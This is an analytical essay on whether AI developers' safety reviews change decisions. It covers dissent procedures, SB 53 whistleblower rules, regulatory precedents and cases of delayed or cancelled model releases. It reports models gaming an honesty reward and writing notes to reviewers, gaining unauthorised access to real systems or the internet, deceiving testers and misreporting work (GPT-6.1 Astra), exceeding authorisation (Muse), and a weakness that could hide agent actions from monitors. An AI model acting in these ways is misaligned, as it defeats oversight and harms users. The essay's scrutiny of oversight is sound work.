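The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July requires staff who prepare a risk report to ask colleagues to look for weaknesses in it. The feedback goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the decision, and then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the feedback or a reply to it.

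External reviewers have to state where they disagree and why, and Anthropic promises not to restrict what they publish, except for confidential information. But Anthropic has to commission a full external review only if a report covers a highly capable model and contains significant redactions, or if the trust asks for one. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the trust had not asked for a full review of the August 2026 report.

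Anthropic also lets staff report possible breaches of the policy anonymously. It expanded the reporting channels in an update released internally in February 2026 and publicly in March, and added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) points out that the procedure covers only suspected breaches of this policy and is not a complete whistleblowing policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets employees raise concerns about violations of the framework or how the company applies it.

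These channels suit an employee who thinks the company has broken its rules. They are less useful to a reviewer who thinks everyone followed the rules but reached the wrong answer, which is the kind of disagreement to expect in a hard case.

Former employees may find it easier to speak, depending on their contracts. William Saunders, who left OpenAI in February 2024, told a Senate committee that departing staff would lose their equity in the company unless they agreed not to criticise it. OpenAI abandoned those terms in May 2024. Anthropic promises in its policy not to use such agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns.

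### What California's whistleblower rule protects

SB 53 gives some dissenters legal protection. Under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports either a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the Act. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report is true, and can make it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

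Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that whistleblowing contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

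Critics of SB 53's whistleblower rule mostly object to how few people and dangers it covers. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear how many staff that includes, and notes that the rule excludes contractors even though developers often hire them to test models. The danger must also threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The rule does not explicitly protect employees who go public. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating, although the employee can also sue.

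An article in Tech Policy Press adds that the caveats will make lawsuits long and expensive. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), a San Francisco Public Press investigation, traced the narrow coverage to amendments made in early September 2025. Earlier drafts had protected contractors, board members and all employees.

SB 53 protects certain employees who report a sufficiently large danger before it has hurt anyone. Winshell's comparison with other industries therefore overstates the problem when it lists the Act as giving no protection before harm occurs. The Act also preserves other employees' right to report violations of the law under California's general whistleblower statute.

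Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He told Winshell that if the rule protected too many people, more of them might use it unfairly against companies, and that developers had legitimate trade secrets to protect.

A reviewer who puts the chance of disaster at 3% when the boss puts it at 1% may have no violation to report. SB 53 could still help, because it requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks. If a developer committed in its framework to record and answer dissent, suppressing a dissent could violate the Act, and any employee could report it.

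### NASA, nuclear regulators and the FDA

Some government agencies have formal procedures for this kind of disagreement. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, engineers' worries had not changed managers' minds, and NASA strengthened its procedures afterward. Under NASA's project rules, a team member can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or file a formal dissent. After a dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons. The next level of management decides, the decision goes into the project record, and the dissenter can appeal as far as NASA's administrator.

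In 2006, before the second shuttle flight after the Columbia accident, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, openly recommended against launching because foam might break off part of the fuel tank and damage the shuttle. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, explaining publicly that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, for the same reason. The shuttle returned safely, which doesn't prove Griffin was right, since most risky launches succeed. But anyone could read the objection and his answer before the outcome was known.

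At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee can file a "differing professional opinion" against an agency position. The employee helps choose a panel to review it, a senior manager decides, and the employee can appeal. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at California's Diablo Canyon plant, filed one arguing that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on newly discovered faults. The agency rejected his view and his appeal in 2014, then released the file.

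The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the strongest protection against editing of its scientific reviews. When it approves a new drug, federal law requires it to publish a file that covers disagreements within the review team and how the agency resolved them. Nobody, including the reviewer, may alter a scientific review once it is final.

The FDA's published file on aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, contains an unusually sharp dispute. One of two large trials suggested a benefit at a high dose and the other did not. The FDA's statisticians concluded that the evidence was insufficient. In November 2020, 10 of the FDA's 11 outside advisers voted against treating the favourable trial as the primary evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA nevertheless approved the drug in June 2021 because it reduced the amyloid plaques associated with the disease. The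 file includes the statisticians' objections and senior officials' reasons for overruling them.

Decision-makers overruled the dissenters in all three cases. These disputes are famous, so they aren't a reliable guide to how often such procedures change a decision, and good figures on that seem scarce. But they show that an agency can take dissent seriously enough to publish it and still go ahead, so recorded dissent is better evidence that a review was honest than that it had much influence.

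### Would a written dissent end up in court?

A company lawyer might reasonably object to copying these procedures. If a company launches a model after someone has signed a warning that it is dangerous, that warning would be valuable evidence for a plaintiff. California's lawsuit against OpenAI already draws on the company's own disclosures. If staff expect their words to appear in court, they may raise doubts only in conversation, or not at all, and the review would lose the careful written argument that makes dissent useful.

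The government examples don't resolve this objection, because federal agencies are largely immune from damages claims over their policy judgements. Publishing a dissent therefore carries much less legal risk for the FDA than for an AI developer.

Keeping dissent out of the formal record may not protect a company. People with doubts usually mention them in emails and chat messages, which a court can order the company to hand over. An unanswered warning will probably look worse to a jury than one that received a reasoned reply. Such a reply could also help the company show that its public statements were reasonable and made in good faith, which is a defence under SB 53.

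These benefits are greatest for a company that took the warning seriously. If managers ignored it, they have no good reply to put on file, and the record mainly helps the plaintiff. Recorded dissent is a useful marker because keeping it is riskier for a company that ignores warnings.

Legislators could reduce the legal risk of recording dissent. Federal law already bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, and a similar rule could cover dissents filed during a safety review. Staff might then write more freely, but people harmed by a model would lose evidence. Recorded dissent would also become a weaker marker, because a company that ignored its critics could publish their objections with little legal risk.

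### How a company could stage a dissent

A developer that wanted the appearance of debate could ask someone to play devil's advocate, invite objections after setting the launch date, or publish only the minor ones. It could also pick reviewers likely to criticise the methods but accept the conclusion.

The AI examples above are hard to interpret for this reason. Both reviews of the 2025 sabotage report disputed details but endorsed the overall risk level, and METR did much the same in 2026. They may well have agreed because the risk was low. But METR worked under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, so outsiders can't be sure that a review with the opposite conclusion would have been published. Anthropic requested no redactions, and it let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the report, which would have made a missing review conspicuous. METR wants future agreements to allow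 only redactions, not a veto.

Readers can check whether the objection came before the decision and whether the reply gives a reason. They can also ask what the company would have had to do if the critic was right. Accepting Scolese and O'Connor's advice would have meant postponing a shuttle launch, a much bigger change than adding the word "modest" to a report.

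## Do reviews ever stop, delay or change a release?

A developer that holds back a finished model loses revenue, disappoints customers and may let a rival get ahead. It may also have to admit publicly that something is wrong with an expensive product. A company whose review only builds a record has little reason to accept these consequences, which is why a stopped release had a likelihood ratio of 15 in the earlier invented example.

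The same costs make stopped releases rare, and outsiders probably don't hear of all of them. Outsiders usually have only a list of the models that were released.

### What a long run of approvals can prove

Suppose a developer has reviewed 20 models and released all of them. If its review refuses a share *p* of models, and each review is independent of the others, the chance of such a run is:

P(no refusals in 20) = (1 − p)<sup>20</sup>

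The highest refusal rate that still fits the record, at the usual 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/20</sup> ≈ 14%

A review that refuses one model in seven could approve 20 in a row by chance. When there have been no refusals, the statistical rule of three estimates the upper 95% confidence limit on the refusal rate by dividing 3 by the number of reviews, which here gives 15%.

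Lower refusal rates are even harder to rule out. A review that refuses 5% of models would approve 20 in a row 36% of the time. An outsider would need to see 59 straight approvals to rule out a refusal rate of 5%, and 299 to rule out 1%. One refusal in 20 reviews is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%.

The refusal rate also combines reviews of good and bad models, but a review's influence depends on what happens after an adverse finding. If only three of the 20 reviews produced an adverse finding, and the company released all three models as planned, the true chance that an adverse finding stops a release could be as high as 63%. The 20 reviews are not really independent, because one team did them all under one chief executive, so the true uncertainty is greater than calculated here.

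### Changes that a count of refusals misses

A developer with an effective review might never refuse a release, because its staff fix the problems first. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from February 2026, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. Staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It was also adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to an earlier version of the model, discarding three days of training, and changed the exercises that had taught it these habits.

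In April the company went further and froze all changes to its main training exercises for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the exercises for problems such as rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and put those back only after fixing them. Neither step would appear in a count of refused releases, though both resulted from adverse findings and took up the company's time.

The possible effects of a review on a release run roughly from cheap to expensive:

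1. **A changed caveat.** The developer rewrites part of the system card, as when METR expected Anthropic to add the word "modest" to its risk report.
2. **An added safeguard.** The model comes out on time with stronger protections. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.
3. **Narrower access.** Only selected customers get the model, or its most dangerous abilities.
4. **A delay.** Everyone waits while the developer tests or repairs the model.
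5. **A cancelled release.** The developer abandons that version.

This order reflects how much the company typically gives up, not how much danger each measure removes. A good filter on a product with millions of users could prevent more harm than a two-week delay before releasing an unchanged model. But a caveat is very weak evidence that the review influenced the decision, because a company that ignores its reviewers can add one without giving anything up.

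### The cases and the causes companies gave

The table lists seven adverse outcomes from 2025 and 2026. The last column is a judgement based on the public evidence. OpenAI's delay and restricted rollout of GPT-6 Astra would also qualify.

| Case | What the company did | Cause it gave | Likeliest trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Postponed the release a second time | More safety tests and a check of high-risk areas | Unclear |
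| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Gave access only to selected partners | Cyber abilities found in testing | A review, but not the safety framework |
| Meta's Muse, spring to September 2026 | Delayed the launch by several months | Safety and security work | A review, until competition reportedly ended the delay |
| OpenAI's training, summer 2026 | Paused some training for two weeks and its largest run until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra's cyber abilities | Mainly an incident |
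| Anthropic's training and testing, summer 2026 | Paused higher-risk training for several weeks, along with cyber tests | Models' unauthorised access to real systems | Incidents |
| OpenAI's training, September 2026 | Paused for 11 days | A model in training reached the internet | An incident |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Cancelled the release | The model exceeded its authority and misreported its work | A review |

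### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release cancelled after tests

The best evidence that a review can stop a release is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

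According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Jain said the model showed less "laziness" than its predecessor, meaning it was less likely to slack off when a task got hard. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence, which customers want, against the risk that the model would carry on when it should have stopped to ask.

Jain also said the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but the Journal did not identify the evaluations, as The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out. The news came at an awkward time for OpenAI to lose a flagship product, a day before its annual developer conference.

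If the reported account is right, OpenAI acted because of the test results, though other pressures may well have made its leaders less willing to accept bad ones. Eight days earlier, another OpenAI model had reached the internet during training, and the company was already under heavy scrutiny over Hugging Face. But OpenAI said the model in that incident was not GPT-6.1 Astra, so the incident does not explain Astra's poor test scores.

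The cancellation led to a fairly short delay. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers who expected the earlier version in October waited between two and a half and seven extra weeks. A company can abandon a version more easily when the next one is nearly ready. Readers can't tell whether GPT-6.2 fixed the problem unless OpenAI names the two evaluations and publishes both models' scores.

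### Claude Mythos Preview: a restriction the framework did not require

Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put the model on general sale. In testing, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic wrote that "based on these findings" it would offer the model only to a few partners, who maintain important software and could use the model for defence.

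This looks like a review that drove a decision, and the finding, the decision and the link between them are all public. But according to a footnote in the card, the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", so Anthropic's own safety framework did not require it.

The rest of the card is consistent with the footnote. Under the policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) and automated research. It concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It thought the risk from novel weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone, though with substantial uncertainty. The cyber results, which led to the restriction, are in a separate section.

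Some commenters on the forum post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* took the footnote as evidence that the framework failed to control the release. Others thought Anthropic had seen a specific danger outside the framework's main concerns and dealt with it sensibly. Both can be true, because the staff who tested the model, rather than the framework, influenced the decision.

If a rule in Anthropic's framework had required the restriction, outsiders could expect the company to restrict the next model with similar abilities, and could accuse it of breaking the rule if it didn't. The restriction was voluntary, so they can't rely on a rule for either. Without such a rule, it isn't clear that SB 53 would have stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos Preview widely. Six weeks earlier, the company had also revised the framework to drop its promise to pause. The case is therefore good evidence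 about the judgement of Anthropic's leaders in April 2026, but much weaker evidence about what they or their successors would do under more pressure.

Anthropic may have had other motives. Large models can be expensive to run, and a product that only a few companies can have attracts attention. But Anthropic's next release fits the stated reason fairly well. In June, it released the next model of this class in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, came with safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, without the relevant safeguards, went only to a small number of trusted partners. If Anthropic had restricted access just to save computing power, it would have had less reason to divide its customers this way.

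The card also describes a 24-hour internal review of whether an early version of the model might damage Anthropic's own systems. This was the company's first such review, and it took place before staff could use the model widely, so an adverse finding could have prevented that access. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February.

### Muse: a delay that ended when a rival appeared

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in a post on 15 September that the company had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Muse is a personal agent, an app that operates other software on a user's behalf. Zuckerberg presented the delay as something any developer could do without waiting for the rest of the industry.

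The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent* supports the first half of his account. Vishal Shah, a Meta vice president, said the company had a releasable version of the agent by the time its Muse Spark model came out in April. Employees who tested Muse had found that it sometimes disobeyed commands or led people to buy from fraudulent websites. Meta spent months on the agent's safety features and launched it in September, a delay of about five months.

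The article gives a less flattering account of how the delay ended. In August, an agent from Instinct, a 14-person startup, was becoming popular. Three people with knowledge of a meeting that month said Zuckerberg told two top executives that Muse was ready despite the risks. Two of the sources said both executives knew of safety concerns from recent tests, including a case in which Muse had changed a user's password without permission. Meta launched Muse on 8 September. A spokesperson disputed that pressure from Instinct prompted the launch and repeated that Meta had delayed the product to get it right.

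If the sources are correct, the same review had a lot of influence in May and very little in August. That can happen even if a company takes its reviewers seriously. In the earlier invented example, launching after an adverse finding had an expected cost of about $33 million and delaying cost $5 million, so the company waited. If a rival's success raises the cost of delay to $40 million, the company launches, even though the finding and its credibility are unchanged.

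A delay is evidence of how much a review can influence a release when the developer would lose a certain amount by waiting. Muse had some problems after launch, such as giving a user's address to a seller without permission. It also had 1.8 million daily users, which suggests how much the developer would have lost by delaying further.

### Pauses that followed incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their training. These pauses don't quite fit the scale above, because some of the affected models had no launch date.

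OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the July attack on Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence from a review that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks after that paper, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI described the two-week pause as following the Hugging Face incident and said it had restarted the large run on 28 August. That makes the incident the more likely cause of the two-week pause.

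OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, citing the model's cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on one of its own models over cyber concerns. OpenAI also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and it estimated that its monitoring in general added about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered. A developer that only wanted a record could have used much less computing power.

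Anthropic's pauses have a clearer cause. On 30 July it reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, and on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own tests. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. The forum post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* argues that stopping the reinforcement learning was plausibly by far the most expensive of these measures, and so the one that matters.

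In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Anthropic deserves credit for responding to real events, but the pauses are evidence of how it handles incidents, and only weak evidence of whether an adverse test result would have had the same effect. If anything, they suggest the weakness that Rae and Alexander call probative blindness, since the audits had given people too much confidence.

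OpenAI paused again after 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. An incident started this pause, but testing affected how it ended. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its training systems, and that they found weaknesses in almost every service that gave models limited internet access. OpenAI patched the software and decided to train its most advanced models without internet access.

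In August, OpenAI said it expected staff to pause an activity after a highest-priority alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Mint reports that in the September incident, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. If this was a highest-priority alert, the response took much longer than OpenAI's rule allowed.

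Outsiders have limited means of checking such repairs. In an earlier pilot review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the two organisations had not verified this.

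Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign. She argued that pacing should mean giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) was more doubtful that developers would keep taking that time under market pressure. If the reported account is accurate, the Muse launch three weeks later fits that concern.

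### How often do reviewers elsewhere refuse?

It would help to know what refusal rate to expect from a review that works. Two American procedures give very different answers.

The FDA can refuse to approve a drug, and the company has to prove its case. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval of Initial Applications for New Drugs* (Sacks et al., 2014) examined 302 applications that companies first submitted between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved only half of them (151) in the first round of review, even though the companies had spent years on these drugs and knew the agency's standards. It approved another 71 later, after a median delay of 435 days. Many of the problems concerned whether a drug worked and at what dose, so these figures don't measure safety decisions alone.

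The success rate depends heavily on which cases are counted. If Sacks and colleagues had counted only the 222 drugs that eventually won approval, the first-round success rate would have been 68% instead of 50%. The problem is more extreme with system cards, because an outsider who counts only released models will always find that 100% of them got through review.

Environmental impact statements, by contrast, don't require a federal agency to drop a project, however bad the expected effects. The agency that wants to build or permit something usually prepares the statement itself, and it has to consider the option of doing nothing. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court explained that the law prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

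Environmental review has no real equivalent of the FDA's first-round approval rate, because no independent reviewer can refuse a project. The nearest thing is a referral, in which the Environmental Protection Agency or another agency takes its objection to the White House's Council on Environmental Quality. Agencies have made only a few dozen referrals since the 1970s, out of many thousands of environmental impact statements, and the council cannot veto a project.

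But agencies often change projects during these studies. They may move a road away from a wetland or add protections for wildlife, sometimes to keep the effects below the level that would require a full statement. A count of refusals would leave out nearly all of this influence, and it would also leave out the three days of training that Anthropic discarded.

Safety reviews at AI developers are organised much more like environmental impact statements than drug approvals, because the same company builds the model, reviews it and decides whether to release it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, cannot block a release. If a developer's review refused models at the FDA's rate, the chance of 20 straight approvals would be about one in a million, so a record like that would show that the review was much more lenient than the FDA's. The review could still have influenced safeguards, access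 or timing, so a reader would have to check those too.

### Could the company have needed the delay anyway?

Products are late for many reasons, and "we need more time for safety" sounds better than "it isn't good enough yet". A sceptic could say that companies relabel ordinary delays as safety delays.

OpenAI's open-weight model illustrates the difficulty. On 11 July 2025, a week before the model was due, Sam Altman postponed its release indefinitely. He said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas again, and that nobody could recall the weights once they were out. That is a real reason for extra care. But Liberal.gr's *OpenAI*, relaying TechCrunch, notes that OpenAI had already postponed the model once that summer, with Altman saying only that the company had achieved something unexpected. On the day of the second delay, the Chinese developer Moonshot released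 Kimi K2, an open model that beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding tests.

Aidan Clark, who led the project, said that "our bar for an open source model is high", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. He could have meant safety, quality or both. OpenAI released the model on 5 August with a study in which its staff had trained it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The study shows that relevant safety work took place, but it doesn't establish that this work required the delay.

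Relabelling ordinary delays as safety delays can greatly weaken this marker. Suppose 40% of launches slip for ordinary reasons, and a company whose review only builds a record blames safety for one in four of those delays. It would then announce a "safety delay" for 10% of its launches. In the earlier invented example, that rate reduced the likelihood ratio of a stopped release from 15 to 3.

Some details make relabelling less plausible. A company that only wanted more time would have no need to say that its model was more deceptive than the last one, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. A vague reference to further testing is much easier to invent. Relabelling is also less plausible if the company had set a release date before the bad result, and if it later says what it changed during the delay. The reason a delay ended can also be informative. Anthropic offered a general-use model of the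 Mythos class once it had added safeguards that blocked the dangerous uses. Meta reportedly released Muse once a competitor had become popular.

In September 2026 Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, so a company that announced a safety delay that month could expect some praise. When announcing a delay earns praise, more companies will do it, and each announcement becomes weaker evidence that safety reviews drive decisions.

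A developer can also relabel a safety delay as an ordinary one. If it finds a serious problem, it may tell customers that the product needs polishing, because a public safety warning could attract regulators and be cited in a lawsuit. Outsiders would then record an ordinary delay, or nothing at all if the company had never announced the model.

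## How much of a report is carried over from earlier ones?

Developers rarely write a system card from scratch when they update a model. A reader who puts two consecutive cards side by side will find a lot of familiar text, which can come from three kinds of reuse:

- **Reused wording.** The developer describes its policies or training data in the same sentences as before.
- **Reused methods.** It runs the same tests on the new model and reports new scores.
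- **Reused findings.** It applies a conclusion about an earlier model to the new one.

Only reused findings bear directly on whether anyone examined the new model. If a developer reuses its conclusion about the previous model, its review can't detect a danger that only the new one has. Reused findings also played a part in the Boeing 787 and Columbia cases. Reused methods are usually a good sign, because running the same test on two models is the best way to compare them.

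### Walruses in the Gulf of Mexico

Oil companies' spill response plans are a well-documented case of safety plans that shared text. In April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, and eight weeks later a congressional subcommittee questioned the heads of five oil companies. The hearing transcript, *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2010), records what the committee had found in the five companies' plans, each more than 500 pages long.

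One contractor, The Response Group, had written all five plans. Ed Markey, who chaired the hearing, called their content "90 percent identical" but did not explain how he measured this. Four plans discussed protecting walruses, which do not live in the Gulf. Potts quotes ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, calling the walruses "an embarrassment". Three plans listed a phone number for the same marine scientist, who had died in 2005, according to press coverage collected by the Society of Environmental Journalists.

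The shared text was only part of the problem. Wolfarth, a critic of the plans, accepted that there is nothing fundamentally wrong with planning a similar response to similar disasters. Copying the phone number would have done no harm if it had been correct. But plans for a warm sea repeated a finding, presumably made for Arctic waters, about which animals needed protection, and the Interior Department approved them anyway.

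The plans also contained reassuring claims about how large a spill the companies could handle. BP said it could handle 250,000 barrels a day, far more than was leaking from the well it was failing to control. The other companies named the same equipment contractor and the same stock of dispersant in Kiln, Mississippi, so the five plans gave much less assurance than they appeared to.

The mention of walruses is better evidence of unchecked copying than Markey's 90% figure. A detail that cannot be true in the new setting shows that nobody checked that passage properly, whereas a high percentage of overlap may only show that the companies had similar things to describe. In a system card, the equivalent would be a model name, date or comparison left over from an earlier version.

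### How to measure shared text

A common method splits each document into every run of three consecutive words, then compares the two lists:

Overlap = sequences found in both documents ÷ different sequences found in either

The committee's chairman, Henry Waxman, read out nearly identical sentences from two of the plans. Part of BP's was "BP will activate the oil spill response plan and assemble a team". ExxonMobil's version was "ExxonMobil will activate the oil spill response and assemble a team". The three-word sequences are:

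| In both | Only in BP's | Only in ExxonMobil's |
|---|---|---|
| will activate the | BP will activate | ExxonMobil will activate |
| activate the oil | spill response plan | spill response and |
| the oil spill | response plan and | response and assemble |
| oil spill response | plan and assemble | |
| and assemble a | | |
| assemble a team | | |

Six of the 13 distinct sequences appear in both fragments, an overlap of 46%. The overlap is low even though the fragments differ only in the company's name and one missing word, because each edit alters up to three sequences. The full sentences share 31 of 42 sequences, or 74%. The measure works better on long documents, where a few small edits affect the result less.

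Reusing a standard methods paragraph raises the overlap between reports. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) both explain a set of difficult test conversations called Production Benchmarks. The explanations are 123 and 120 words long, and the only difference is that the later one no longer calls the tests new and more challenging. They share 115 of 124 word sequences (93%).

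If each explanation of the method is followed by results containing 60 sequences, with none in common, the overlap for the whole passage is 115 ÷ (124 + 60 + 60), or 47%, even though every result is new.

The measure can also miss the most important change in a document. Deleting the word "not" from a 500-word summary could reverse its conclusion about whether a model is dangerous, but the overlap would still be about 99%.

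No published study appears to have measured text overlap between successive system cards. The closest work studies the much larger collection of model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) compares the headings and word counts of those cards with proposed templates, and examines whether similarity is associated with more downloads. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) measures how the short descriptive data attached to related models changes. It also finds that half the model cards on the site have fewer than about 240 words, so these cards are a poor guide to what is normal in a long safety report.

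### OpenAI's addendum and its reruns

OpenAI was open about what it carried over to GPT-5.1 in November 2025. In a short addendum to the GPT-5 system card, it said the safeguards were largely the same and referred readers to the original card for the assessment of dangerous capabilities.

In the addendum, OpenAI applied GPT-5's High rating for biological and chemical risk to GPT-5.1, along with the same safeguards. For cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, it tested near-final versions of the GPT-5.1 models and concluded that they had no plausible chance of reaching High. It did not publish the scores from those tests.

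Carrying over an adverse finding is much safer than carrying over a favourable one. A developer that assumes its new model is as dangerous as the last may keep some unnecessary safeguards, but one that skips testing because it assumes the new model is as safe as the last may miss a new danger. OpenAI carried over the High rating and says it ran new tests to support the two reassuring conclusions.

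The addendum also contains new scores for everyday safety. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on harassment, hateful language and sexual content, and it also did worse on self-harm prompts that included images. OpenAI could not have taken those results from the GPT-5 card.

However, referring back to an old assessment can leave readers unsure which model it covers. The GPT-5.1 addendum covers two models, Instant and Thinking, but applies the biological rating to "GPT-5.1". Six months later, OpenAI described GPT-5.5 Instant as the first Instant model it had treated as High for biology and chemistry, "as well as" for cybersecurity. The two statements are compatible if the addendum's rating applied only to Thinking, or if GPT-5.5 Instant was the first Instant model treated as High in both areas at once. Readers can't tell from these documents which safeguards GPT-5.1 Instant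 had.

The GPT-5.5 Instant card is a better example of how to reuse methods. It shows the new scores next to those of three earlier Instant models. OpenAI took the older scores from the latest versions of those models instead of copying the figures published at launch. When OpenAI changed how it scored answers to health questions, it also recalculated the earlier results.

These comparisons showed two statistically significant declines. On the difficult conversations, the score for avoiding disallowed gore fell from 0.867 for GPT-5.3 Instant to 0.703, and the score for sexual content fell from 0.857 to 0.806. OpenAI said it used additional safeguards to keep graphic erotic material from reaching users.

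### Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro

Two consecutive Google model cards show that parts of the same document can age very differently. Google DeepMind published the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) in November and the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) in February.

| Part of the card | Repeated, or replaced by a link to the old card | New in February |
|---|---|---|
| Model information | Input and output limits; architecture (link) | Statement that the model is based on Gemini 3 Pro |
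| Training data | Contents and processing (links) | Nothing |
| Hardware and software | Both entries (links) | Nothing |
| Distribution | Most products and all the terms | NotebookLM added, AI Mode removed |
| Capability tests | Introduction and layout | Benchmark scores |
| Intended use | Suitable uses; limitations and acceptable use (links) | Nothing of substance |
| Content safety | Test descriptions; approach, policies and risks (links) | Automated scores and results from human testers |
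| Dangerous capabilities | The same five subjects and thresholds | Results for all five, and an account of the testing schedule |

None of the conclusions about dangerous capabilities changed. Google found that both models were below all of its capability thresholds, which it calls "critical capability levels". Both had reached its alert threshold for cybersecurity, which is set lower to give early warning.

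Some of the results behind those conclusions did change. On a set of AI research tasks, the average score rose from 1.04 to 1.27 on a scale based on human performance. The new model also almost always passed three tests of situational awareness (whether a model understands its own circumstances) that no earlier model had solved consistently. The highest measured effect on manipulation was the same for both models.

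The new card gives less information about cybersecurity than the November card, which reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of 12 hard challenges from one set and none of 13 from a newer one. The new card reports an increase in ability but no scores, so readers can't see how much closer the model had come to the threshold. For more detail on the new model's evaluations, Google refers readers to a report on Gemini 3 Pro.

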